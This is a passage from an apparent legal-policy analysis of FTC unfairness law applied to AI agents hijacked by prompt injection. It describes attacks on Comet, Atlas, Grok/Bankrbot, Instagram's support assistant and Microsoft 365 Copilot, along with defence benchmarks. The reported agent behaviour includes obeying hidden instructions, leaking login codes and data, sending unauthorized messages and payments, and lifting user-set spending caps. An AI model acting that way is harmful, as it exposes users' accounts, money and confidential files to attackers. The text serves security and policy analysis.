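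Even after a theft, the vendor has a serious argument that its case differs from Qchex. Qchex only had to check whether its user controlled the bank account, and the FTC argued that it had cost-effective ways to do so. In the mailbox example, the user does control the account, but the agent cannot tell from an email whether she wants this payment. Qchex could also freeze a fraudster's account, as a payment processor can drop a dishonest merchant, but an AI vendor has no account to freeze because the thief never signed up for one.

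The vendor would add that its agent is a general-purpose tool that a criminal has deceived. More than half the value of Qchex's checks came from accounts it later froze for fraud, whereas nearly everything an agent does may be what its user wanted. Ferguson warned in his dissent against holding AI developers responsible for any unlawful use that "some clever fraudster" might make of their products, and a stranger who hides instructions in an email fits that description well.

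But a company that offers a valuable and mostly lawful service can still face an unfairness claim. The FTC sued Walmart in 2022 over in-store money transfers that scammers had persuaded people to send. *Federal Trade Commission v. Walmart Inc* (Shah, 2023) recounts the agency's allegations. Between 2013 and 2018, the companies whose transfer systems Walmart used received at least 226,679 complaints about fraud at its stores, involving at least $197 million. They warned Walmart about stores where a quarter or more of the transfer activity was fraudulent. In 2015, Walmart's policy was for employees who suspected the person collecting the money to pay it out and report it afterwards.

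Walmart (2022) replied that it worked hard to stop criminals and that its cheaper transfers had saved its customers an estimated $2.4 billion in fees. The judge still let the unfairness claim proceed. He rejected a separate claim under the FTC's telemarketing rule because Walmart did not know that particular transfers were helping fraud, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had asked him to dismiss the whole case. Walmart later got permission to appeal, but it settled for $10 million in June 2025, the FTC announced, before the appeals court ruled on how much a company must know.

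The vendor's reply is therefore strongest against the broad charge that it should not have sold an agent that attackers can mislead, and weaker against the narrower charge that the agent paid a new account without asking the user. The agent cannot tell whether the user wants the payment, but the user can, and asking her is about as simple as asking a Qchex user to report a deposit of a few cents. The vendor could still win if thefts were so rare that the burden of answering these questions outweighed the losses they prevented.

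*Neovi* would help the FTC less in a case about an agent that edits and forwards documents all day. Asking the user to approve every message would defeat much of the agent's purpose, and the vendor could fairly argue that, unlike Qchex, it had no easy safeguard to add.

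## Browser agents: substantial injury and what users can avoid

A browser agent reads web pages, clicks and types for its user, often on sites where the user is already logged in. Malicious instructions on a single page can therefore give an attacker access to the user's email, bank account and files. Perplexity, an AI search company, offers a browser with such an agent, Comet, and OpenAI launched its own, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025. Researchers have hijacked the agents in both. To call either product unfair, the FTC would have to show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that users cannot reasonably avoid.

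### A hidden comment in Comet

In August 2025, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib described in *Agentic Browser Security* how a Reddit comment could cause a Comet user to lose her Perplexity account. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was building its own agent. When a user asked Comet to summarize a page, it passed part of the page to the model without distinguishing the page's text from her request.

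The researchers hid instructions in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks it. The user only asked Comet for a summary. Comet then looked up her email address in her account settings, requested a one-time login code, opened her Gmail to read the code, and posted the address and the code as a reply to the comment. An attacker who read the reply could take over the account. Browsers normally stop one website from reading data on another, but that protection did not help because the agent had the user's own access to every site.

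Brave reported the flaw on 25 July. Perplexity issued a first fix within two days, and Brave found it incomplete the next day. The flaw appeared to be fixed by 13 August, but Brave discovered that similar attacks still worked after it published its findings a week later. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) disclosed another way to attack Comet that October. The following March, researchers at Zenity Labs showed that a malicious calendar invitation could make Comet's agent hand over files from the user's computer and passwords from 1Password, a password manager. The OECD's *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft* (2026), an entry in its public AI incident monitor, notes that patches followed but that default settings left some exposure.

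Perplexity's quick first response would count in its favour, since the FTC charged HTC and Nomad with having no proper process for handling vulnerability reports. The agency could still ask why Comet needed access to a user's email to summarize a Reddit page. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib had proposed two precautions that do not depend on the model recognizing an attack, which were to separate the agent from ordinary browsing and to require confirmation before sensitive actions such as sending an email.

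### Atlas and its warnings

OpenAI released Atlas with warnings and controls. Fortune (2025) reported that people demonstrated injections within days, including one that hid "copy to clipboard" actions in a page's buttons. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, published a message about the risk, which a security blogger reposted with comments (mbgsec (2025), *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*). He recommended "logged out mode", in which the agent works without the user's credentials, for any task that did not need their accounts. He thought logged-in use was best suited to narrow tasks on very trusted sites.

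Atlas also required users to keep the tab open while the agent worked on a sensitive site ("Watch Mode"), and the agent paused for confirmation before steps such as a purchase. Kaul Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas. If so, the FTC could use Atlas as evidence that a competitor had found these precautions practical two months after Brave proposed them.

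OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a program the company trained to search for successful prompt injections. In one test, the program planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent followed the instructions in the planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI retrained the agent's model against such attacks and gave the new version to all Atlas users, but it wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

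Vendors responded differently to the same report. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) covers a June 2026 disclosure by the security company LayerX. LayerX's malicious page posed as a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, and agents that accepted the puzzle's rules then revealed login credentials. The Chinese trade reporter 文少 (2026) writes in *ChatGPT、Anthropic等六款AI浏览器被曝安全漏洞* that the flaw affected six products. OpenAI fixed Atlas, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and Anthropic's fix for its Claude extension for Chrome did not work.

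OpenAI scheduled Atlas to shut down on 9 August 2026, but its successor raises the same issues. The Next Web (2026) reported that the ChatGPT desktop app would get a built-in browser that can log into accounts and download files.

### Who has lost anything

All of these attacks were demonstrations. No public report appears to document a thief using prompt injection to take money from a Comet or Atlas user. The recorded losses from 2025 and 2026 involve other kinds of AI system, and each differs from the mailbox example in an important way.

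The clearest theft by injection took place in May 2026 and involved Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and Bankrbot, a bot that trades cryptocurrency on instructions posted there. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the attacker sent Grok's wallet a membership token, then asked Grok to translate a Morse code message and pass it on to Bankrbot. The message ordered a transfer of 3 billion DRB tokens, and Bankrbot carried it out. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. But the wallet was not a consumer's, since it was controlled through Grok's own X account, and about 80% of the money was returned, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

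Ordinary consumers were harmed when attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* puts the number at up to 20,225 over nearly seven weeks in 2026. Attackers asked the chatbot to link their own email address to someone else's account, SecurityWeek reported, and then reset the password. Hackers claimed to have taken short account names worth more than half a million dollars, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Meta switched off the tool, cancelled the reset links and made affected users change their passwords.

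In the Instagram case, the attackers typed their requests openly rather than hiding instructions in outside material, and the recovery tool failed to check that the email address belonged to the account. The case is much like HTC's, in that ordinary software could have performed the missing check. It also shows what happens to consumers when an AI system acts for the wrong person.

A user can also lose money without any attacker. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He said he could not pay, and eventually spent nearly €4,000 to attend. His loss is evidence that an agent's unwanted commitments can be expensive, but not that criminals are exploiting agents.

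Attempts are better documented. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for injected instructions in an archive that adds 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Malicious examples rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though most of what Google found was crude and looked like pranks or experiments. The archive excludes most social media and all private email, where the mailbox attack would occur. In July, the security company Zscaler reported websites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*).

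A complaint against a browser vendor today would therefore rest on likely harm, and would face the objection that defeated the FTC's first complaint against D-Link. The agency has stronger evidence than it had then, because attackers are already attempting prompt injection, but it would still need evidence that some of them succeed.

### How small losses add up

The FTC can find substantial injury in small losses spread across many people. Orkin, a pest control company, had sold termite guarantees that customers could renew for life at an annual fee fixed in the contract. In 1980 it began telling about 207,000 of them that the fee would rise. By 1984 the increases had brought in about $7.5 million, or around $53 for each of the 143,000 customers whose fees had gone up. In *Orkin Exterminating Company Inc v. Federal Trade Commission* (1988), the Eleventh Circuit upheld the FTC's finding that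 the increases were unfair.

Some injections could also cause small losses to many people. Google found websites with hidden text meant to make AI assistants promote one business over others. If such text led a shopping agent to choose a product that cost $10 too much, and 300,000 users bought it, they would lose $3 million in total, and few would notice. The FTC would have trouble proving what each user would otherwise have paid. That was easy in Orkin's case because the contracts stated the fee.

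Time spent on repairs also counts toward substantial injury, as the Ninth Circuit accepted in Qchex's case. If each of the 20,225 Instagram users had spent two hours recovering an account, the lost time would be worth about $800,000 at $20 an hour, whether or not the hackers ever sold an account.

Exposure of private information is harder to value, and the LabMD case left open whether it is an injury in itself. The FTC would have a stronger case if an agent had leaked passwords or bank details, which thieves can turn into money, than if it had revealed an embarrassing email that nobody misused. The agent's false resignation letter falls in between. The user might lose wages if her employer believed it, but if she corrected it within the hour, her injury might be little more than distress, which the FTC does not ordinarily count.

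### What users could foresee and prevent

Courts consider whether consumers could have avoided an injury either before or after it happened. Consumers can prevent an injury if they have reason to anticipate it and the means to avoid it, or repair it afterwards if they know of a way to do so. Orkin's customers could do neither. Nothing in their contracts indicated that the fee might rise, and competitors would also have charged them more. Orkin canceled the increase for some customers who complained, but it did not mention this option in its standard letter.

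The Ninth Circuit decided the other way in 2012, in a case about a credit card's annual fee. Gary Davis claimed that HSBC, which issued the card, had not adequately disclosed the fee. He sued privately under California law, but the court applied the FTC's unfairness test. The online application included an instruction in large bold type to read the terms, and he had to tick a box accepting them before he could finish. As Courthouse News quotes the ruling, this gave a reasonable consumer "reason to anticipate" a fee and "the means to avoid" it. Davis could also have cancelled within 90 days and had the fee refunded. Instead, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Gary Davis v. HSBC Bank Nevada, N.A., et al*, he never activated the card and paid the fee for five years.

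The law professor Rebecca Tushnet criticized part of the court's reasoning. The court thought the words "Other restrictions may apply" in an advertisement should have led Davis to read the terms, but Tushnet (2012) would have taken them to mean that the bank might reject some applicants. Her objection matters for AI vendors because their warnings are often just as general, and a user can learn from such a warning that a risk exists without learning what to do about it.

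### Warned users

OpenAI would have a better argument from *Davis* than a vendor that had not warned its users, because it told them that injection was unsolved, named the kinds of request that made it more likely, and offered a safer mode. A user who read all this and then told a logged-in agent to "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" would be ignoring specific advice.

A user who followed the advice would still be at some risk, since OpenAI itself says that narrow instructions make attacks harder but do not eliminate them. Davis could read the fee and decline the card, whereas Comet's user could not see the hidden comment and had no reason to think that summarizing a Reddit page could expose her email. To heed a warning that any page may be dangerous, she would have to distrust the whole web, which the browser is meant to help her use.

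Where the vendor puts the warning also matters. HSBC put its notice in the application that Davis had to complete. Many Atlas users would never have seen Stuckey's message or a post on OpenAI's security blog, so the FTC would look at what appeared on screen when a user connected an account or started a task.

The FTC would also compare the warnings with how the vendor promoted the product. OpenAI announced in its February 2026 release notes, *ChatGPT Atlas* (2026), that the agent had become more persistent at tedious tasks, such as going through hundreds of emails. That is close to the broad use OpenAI had advised against two months earlier. A user could reasonably conclude that the vendor considers the tasks it recommends safe enough.

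### Users who approved the payment

The vendor's argument is much stronger if the user in the mailbox example approved the $900 payment. If the browser showed her the amount and the new account number and asked whether she wanted to pay, she had a reason to refuse and a way to do so. OpenAI advises users to check that each action is correct before confirming it. A court could well find that she could have avoided the loss by reading the confirmation request.

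But people often approve such requests without reading them. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and other colleagues found that 17% of participants in a laboratory study paid attention to an app's permissions while installing it. In their online survey, 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests.

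That rate does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably for things the users wanted. Programmers may also behave differently from people shopping or paying bills. But someone who has approved fifty harmless requests in a row is likely to look less closely at the next one, and a vendor with approval data can see this. The vendor could make the agent ask less often about trivial steps, so that a question about money stands out.

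The wording of the request therefore matters more than the click. If the browser only asked "Allow the agent to continue?", the user did not approve a specific payment. Approval also means little if the agent writes the description, because an injected agent might describe the stranger's account as the plumber's. Ordinary software should take the amount and account number from the payment request and display them. Even then, a user who has never paid this plumber may not recognize a wrong number, so the vendor could also show where the number came from.

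These issues arise only if the agent asks the user for approval. Comet's user approved only a summary, so Perplexity could not have relied on her consent for anything the agent did after that.

### Access the user could have withheld

A vendor could also argue that the user should have kept the agent out of her accounts. In its broadest form this argument is weak, because an agent that pays emailed bills cannot work without access to her mailbox and payment account.

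The argument is stronger when the user gave the agent more access than the task needed. OpenAI recommends logging in only to the sites a task requires, and the plumber's bill does not require access to her tax records. The FTC's judgment would depend largely on how easily she could limit the agent's access and on the vendor's default setting. The blogger who reposted Stuckey's message liked logged-out mode but doubted that people would use it "when logged in mode is right there". Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) note in *Agents of Chaos* that OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, by default has access to all files, credentials and services on the computer where its owner installs it.

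In June 2026 OpenAI added a stricter option for ChatGPT called Lockdown Mode, which reduces the risk of data theft by switching off live browsing, agent mode and deep research (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*). It gives careful users a real choice, but they must give up the agent altogether. According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, researchers got around Lockdown Mode that November with HTML pop-ups and reached a user's entire chat history, and OpenAI then patched the flaw.

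Settings protect a user only if the agent cannot change them. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) describes tests at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten leading models bypassed policies their users had set and lifted spending caps. A user who had set a cap in such a system would have done everything a court could expect of her, and the vendor could hardly blame her if its own agent removed the cap.

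Meta might try to extend this argument to the Instagram case. ThaiCERT's *Instagram Users Urged to Enable 2FA After Vulnerability Found* explains that the attackers could take over only accounts without two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Meta could say that its users had a free and well-known way to protect themselves. Users had good reason to turn it on to guard against stolen passwords, but no reason to expect Meta's support assistant to send a stranger the reset link.

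### Refunds from the bank

The Ninth Circuit held in Qchex's case that a refund does not undo the whole injury. That holding would count against the vendor, who would argue that the user had repaired her injury by getting the $900 back from the bank. It is also somewhat uncertain whether the bank has to pay when an agent is involved.

The federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits what consumers lose to unauthorized transfers from their accounts if they report the transfers in time. But a transfer does not count as unauthorized if the consumer gave the person who made it the means of access to her account, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. A bank could argue that the user gave her agent that access. She could reply that the statute refers to a person, that software is not one, and that the thief ordered the payment. Until courts settle the point,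 she cannot count on a refund, and a vendor that relies on refunds is depending on the bank to pay for its agent's mistake.

Users cannot recover many losses through a bank. The hidden text that Zscaler found contained a request for cryptocurrency, which a victim usually cannot recover unless the recipient cooperates. No bank can retrieve a forwarded tax return or a stolen password. Davis, by contrast, knew about the charge and could have recovered the whole fee from HSBC itself by cancelling the card. A vendor could rely on his case if it repaid stolen money itself and told every affected user how to claim, which Orkin did not tell its customers.

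### Confirmations switched off

The FTC's hardest case would be a user who, before the stranger's email arrived, had chosen to turn off the confirmation step that would probably have saved her $900. The commissioners wrote in 1980 that they meant to protect consumers' choices, and turning off that step looks like one. If the vendor had warned her on screen that the agent would now pay new accounts without asking, and that hostile emails could exploit this, the vendor would have a strong defense under *Davis*.

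The FTC's best reply would be to point to how the vendor designed the confirmation setting. If one setting controlled every confirmation, a user who only wanted the agent to stop asking about each click would also have to let it spend her money without asking. The case against the vendor would be stronger still if the browser had interrupted her constantly and then suggested turning confirmations off.

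Vendors also know that many people will switch off confirmations if they can. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them had replaced approval with supervision. A user who leaves an agent paying bills overnight is not supervising it. The resulting losses are predictable because so many people switch off confirmations, but that does not by itself make the losses unavoidable. The vendor can also cite this widespread use as evidence that users value the convenience, which counts as a benefit.

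Her choice to turn off confirmations does not count against other people who are harmed. An injected agent might forward a client's documents from her mailbox or send fraudulent requests to everyone in her address book. Those people never saw the setting, so the vendor could not argue that they should have left confirmations on. Many of Qchex's victims had likewise never heard of Qchex.

A user who switches off confirmations does not give up every other safeguard. The vendor could still cap payments to new accounts or delay them for a few hours without asking her anything. If it did neither, the FTC could base its case on that omission, and the vendor would have to explain how she could have avoided a loss that only the vendor could have limited by then.

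## Defences against injection: what they stop and what they cost

The third condition of the unfairness test requires weighing the injury to consumers against what the vendor and its users gain from leaving out a defence. The FTC would therefore want to show that the harm a particular defence would have prevented outweighs those gains.

Researchers test defences by giving an agent ordinary work, such as handling email or paying bills, and planting instructions in the material it reads. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. The share of the user's tasks that the agent still completes shows how much a defence reduces the agent's usefulness. Researchers need both numbers because a defence could stop every attack by making the agent refuse every task.

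### Training the model to resist

OpenAI has kept training its models against an automated attacker, as it did for Atlas. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that this raised the share of indirect injections resisted in the company's own tests from 96.23% to 99.79%.

An outside test was harder. The security company Gray Swan keeps a collection of about 1,800 attacks from public competitions that worked against several models. An attacker allowed 15 attempts had an 8.5% chance of getting at least one past Astra, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On nearly the same collection, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, also from September, reports a success rate of 1.0% for 15 attempts and 0.1% for one. Most other companies' models in that comparison scored between 24% and 53%. With differences this large, a deployer's choice of model is a safeguard,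 and the FTC could ask why a company gave a payment account to one of the weaker models. The comparison dates quickly, though, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version in November.

A low attack success rate also protects users less than it seems to. An attacker can subscribe to the product, try different wordings until one works, and then send that wording to everybody. As Anthropic points out, the same email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarizes it.

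Attackers do much better when they can adapt to their target. Gray Swan built an attack program, trained it on 40 coding scenarios, and then gave it 200 attempts at each one. The strongest version succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because real attackers usually don't know the exact setting and they risk being detected if they keep trying.

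All of those successes came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 has a safeguard against misuse for hacking that passes certain requests to Opus 4.8. It passed on about 64% of the requests in this test, and Opus 4.8 followed some of the injected instructions. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The fallback made no such difference on Gray Swan's fixed collection, so a deployer that relied on that score alone would have missed the problem. A deployer has to test the whole product, including any fallback that other safeguards trigger.

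Training a model to resist injection on some tasks can also leave it vulnerable on others. Meta trained its SecAlign model specifically to resist injection, and 1.9% of attacks succeeded against it on AgentDojo, a widely used test. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports 9.0% on more open-ended tasks, where the share of tasks that SecAlign completed under attack also fell, from about 80% to 53.4%. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paired-email test, SecAlign sent an unwanted reply to 88.2% of the emails with a false claim of authority, compared with 54.0% for the ordinary Llama model it was built from. A vendor that says it trained its model against injection would therefore need test results from the kind of work its product does.

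### Filters

Some filters scan incoming text for injected instructions before the model acts on it, and others check the agent's actions before they run. Anthropic tested both together in 110 browser scenarios. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without the filters and in none with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against another Anthropic model in 129 scenarios.

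Those results are encouraging, but the 110 scenarios used attacks that Anthropic had first developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. They show that the filters stop recycled attacks, but are weaker evidence that the filters stop attacks designed to get past them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injections, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. When attackers adapted to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so those companies would have difficulty claiming they didn't know that a good score on a fixed test can be misleading.

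Filters also perform poorly when nothing in the wording looks like an attack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether two of Meta's filters could pick out the false claims in the same paired emails. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Some filters reduce an agent's usefulness much more than others. *CT0* (2026) describes one that cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but also cut the ordinary tasks completed from 23 to 13 out of 32. A better filter let through only 2 attacks, and the agent still completed 22 tasks. A vendor that could have used the better filter could not justify having none by pointing to the tasks lost with the worse one.

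### Asking the user

OpenAI's card also reports a test of having agents ask users for confirmation. Agents worked in realistic office software where unclear instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes likely. The test did not necessarily involve an attacker, so the results concern unwanted actions in general. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorized transactions in 38.0% of cases, but in only 7.4% when OpenAI gave it a written policy on when to ask the user first. The policy lowered GPT-6 Astra's rate from 6.8% to 4.3%.

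A written policy costs very little, so a vendor that deployed the older model without one would have trouble explaining why. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found a similar effect in a test where a colleague's email asked the agent to do a permitted task and also to send an outsider a message that nobody had approved. GPT-5.4 sent the unapproved message in 34% of scenarios, but never did so once its instructions stated that outside messages needed approval. The same instruction reduced GPT-5.2's rate from 65% to 12%, which is still too high for an agent with access to money.

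These policies rely on the model to determine when to request the user's approval, and an injected instruction may cause it to skip that step. A vendor can prevent this by having the payment software block payments to any new payee until the user approves. The user may still approve the request without reading it.

### Limiting what the agent may do

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) limits the damage an injection can do without trying to detect the injection. A model turns the user's request into a short program before it reads any outside text. The system then runs that program step by step. It labels each piece of data by its source and checks those labels against its rules before every tool call (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025).

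In the mailbox example, the program would find the plumber's bill, read the amount and account number, and pay. The stranger's email could not add a second payment, because the steps were set before the agent opened the mailbox. If the stranger instead posed as the plumber, the account number would be labelled as coming from an email, and a rule could block the payment or require the user's approval.

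This security can stop an agent from completing many ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun in which none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own design completed 59. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its rules switched on, because the rules were so strict that they made many tasks impossible. Developers of rival systems ran both tests, and the *SecureClaw* team had to adapt CaMeL to fit its test, so the figures may somewhat understate CaMeL's performance. Still, a vendor of a general assistant could reasonably argue that the protection isn't worth losing more than half of the assistant's tasks. A company whose agent only pays bills would lose much less, since it could write the rules around that one job.

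Other designs provide less certain protection so that the agent stays useful. *Kairos* (2026) describes one that cut the success rate of attacks on open-ended tasks from 37.8% to 1.7%. When not under attack, the agent completed almost as many tasks with the defence as without it (51.7% against 53.3%), but during attacks it completed 37.1%, compared with 55.5% without the defence.

*The Same Zero* (2026) compares two defences on simulated banking tasks. Without a defence, the agent completed 86.6% of tasks and 4.3% of attacks succeeded. A filter that restricted which tools the agent could use stopped every attack but cut task completion to 25.0%. The other defence, a gate, checked details such as the recipient and account before each action ran. It let through 0.5% of attacks, and the agent completed 79.7% of tasks.

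All three attacks that got past the gate changed the user's password. The researchers also noticed that the gate looked for a field called "recipient", while the email tool's field was called "recipients". That is an ordinary programming mistake, and a vendor that shipped a similar one could not blame it on how language models work.

Products on the market have not matched the best of these results. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked several popular agent systems in copies of more than 50 common services, including Gmail and PayPal. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Code, at 25.2%. The models were older than Fable 5.1 and Astra, and the researchers had refined their attacks until they worked well. Agents were less vulnerable in financial services than in email and messaging, which is only partly reassuring for the mailbox example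 because that attack arrives by email and ends in a payment.

### Whether injection can ever be prevented

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian support their claim that agents may always fall for injections with a short proof. If the agent in their refund example cannot check the claimed approval, it sees the same text whether the claim is true or false, so it must be equally likely to pay in both cases. An agent that pays 90% of such requests will pay 90% of the fraudulent ones, and an agent that pays only 10% will refuse 90% of the genuine ones. Further training cannot teach the model to tell them apart, because the text is the same.

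They also tested an automated attacker that knew the agent's instructions and could revise its emails. The attacker got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorized reply in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. Unrevised emails had worked in fewer than 1%.

The proof applies only to claims that the agent cannot check. The researchers acknowledge that a cryptographic signature, a company's records or a question to the user can settle some claims. They predict that unverifiable claims will become more common as agents work with less supervision, but a vendor can influence this by deciding what its agent may do alone.

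David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reached a similar view in December 2025, on the grounds that models mix instructions with data, and advised developers to reduce the risk and limit the harm.

### Why an unsolved flaw does not settle the case

If a vendor argues that the law cannot require the impossible, the FTC only has to name an affordable measure that the vendor left out, as it did with HTC's permission checks and Nomad's circuit breakers, and show how much injury that measure would have prevented. The proof even helps the FTC, because one of the options it leaves open is to ask the user.

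For some tasks, no affordable measure may work well enough, and the FTC would have to argue that the agent should not have had the access it was given. The claim that injection is unpreventable then weakens the vendor's case. If no precaution could have reduced the losses, they count against the feature itself, and the vendor has to show that the feature's benefits outweigh them.

The benefits of letting an agent pay bills may well outweigh the harm from injection, if thefts are rare and the service saves people a lot of time. The vendor's case would be much weaker for access that the task did not require, such as Comet's ability to open a user's Gmail while summarizing a Reddit page. Without that access, the user would still have gotten the summary she asked for.

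### A worked example

Whether a defence is worth its cost depends heavily on its exact design, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent has five million users, each of whom makes 20 payments a year through it, and one payment in 20 goes to a new payee. Hostile emails cause 1,000 thefts of $900 a year, a total loss of $900,000. A confirmation step would stop 90% of the thefts, saving $810,000 a year. Each confirmation takes five seconds of a user's time, valued at $20 an hour.

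| | Confirm every payment | Confirm new payees only |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmations a year | 100 million | 5 million |
| Users' time | about 138,900 hours | about 6,900 hours |
| Cost of that time | about $2.8 million | about $139,000 |
| Theft prevented | $810,000 | $810,000 |
| Net effect | loss of about $2 million | gain of about $671,000 |

Confirming every payment would cost users more than three times what it saved them, so the vendor could lawfully leave it out. If the thief's account is always new to the user, confirming only new payees would prevent the same thefts at a twentieth of the cost. A vendor that omitted this step would save its users $139,000 worth of time and expose them to $810,000 in thefts. Unless the step was very expensive to build, the harm from omitting it would outweigh the benefits, which would meet the third condition for unfairness.

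The confirmation step would be worth having even if users were careless. If most of them approved fraudulent requests without looking and the step stopped only one theft in five, it would still save $180,000. If it stopped 90% of thefts, as originally assumed, it would be worth having until each confirmation took about 29 seconds instead of five, which leaves time to show users where an account number came from.

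The answer depends on how common thefts are. If a better-trained model reduced them from 1,000 a year to 100, confirming new payees would save $81,000 and cost $139,000. The vendor could then drop the step, or keep it only for payments above a few hundred dollars. Better training can therefore excuse a vendor from adding a confirmation step, provided it has evidence that thefts are rare. The invented figures used with *Wyndham* also favoured the vendor, because thefts were half as common and each user paid five new accounts a year instead of one.

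A real calculation would be more complicated. It would have to include the hours victims spend recovering their money, which the Ninth Circuit counted as injury in the Qchex case, and genuine payments that arrive late because a user missed the request. It would also have to value stolen documents, which have no simple figure like $900.

### Published standards

Vendors can use advice that several organisations publish on securing AI systems. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose lists of common software flaws many developers use, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models. Its advice includes giving the model no more access than it needs and requiring a person's approval for high-risk actions.

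US government guidance is more general. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in 2023, and its 2024 supplement on generative AI lists direct and indirect prompt injection as security risks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its British counterpart issued guidelines for secure AI development in 2023. The guidelines advise developers to consider security from design through operation, but do not specify which payments an agent should confirm or what attack success rate is acceptable.

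None of this advice is binding, and a vendor that ignored it would not automatically violate Section 5. The advice would mainly serve the FTC as evidence that a vendor had fair warning, like the 2007 guidebook in *Wyndham*. A vendor that had followed the advice could cite it in its defence.

Yao proposes something more specific, a "Reasonable Agent Standard" for negligence and product liability cases. It has four parts:

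- Before any high-risk action, such as one that is irreversible or financially significant, the agent must describe what it plans to do and get the user's confirmation.
- When it gives advice that someone may rely on, it must show its sources and how uncertain it is.
- During long tasks, it must check from time to time that it is still doing what the user wanted.
- The company that controls the records must keep a log of instructions, tool use and approvals that nobody can secretly alter.

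Yao's standard is a proposal for tort law, which governs private claims for compensation, and the FTC has not adopted it. It would still address some of the Eleventh Circuit's objections in *LabMD*, because a judge can check whether a confirmation step or a log exists without deciding whether the vendor's security was reasonable overall. The duty to check in during long tasks is vaguer, so an order based on it would need more detail.

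The confirmation duty closely fits the mailbox example. Yao notes that products like Claude Code already ask for approval before technical steps such as running commands, and would extend this to financial commitments. But a duty covering every payment would require the $2.8 million version of the confirmation step, which the unfairness test does not support. Under Section 5, the FTC would have to limit the duty to payments where the likely theft outweighs the interruption, such as those to new payees.

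A complete log would give both sides evidence of whether the stranger's email caused the payment and what the user saw before it went through. It would also let the vendor count thefts across all its users and judge whether a confirmation step prevents enough of them to justify adding it. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose logs are missing or selective, which would discourage vendors from avoiding liability by not keeping records.

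## Microsoft 365 Copilot: dividing responsibility between model provider and deployer

The company that deploys an agent often did not train its model and often sells to businesses rather than to the people an attack would hurt. In June 2025, for example, researchers disclosed a serious prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. At the time, Copilot ran mainly on OpenAI's models. Microsoft had built the product, and thousands of businesses had given it access to their employees' mail and files. If an attacker had used the flaw, the FTC would have had to decide which of these companies had committed an unfair practice.

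### One email to Copilot

Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, and named it EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions worded as if for a human reader. According to SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the employee did not have to open the email, and the attack began when the employee asked Copilot about a subject it mentioned, such as the company's leave policy. Copilot then found the email and followed its instructions. It put confidential information into a web address in its answer, and the employee's program automatically sent out that address when it tried to load a picture.

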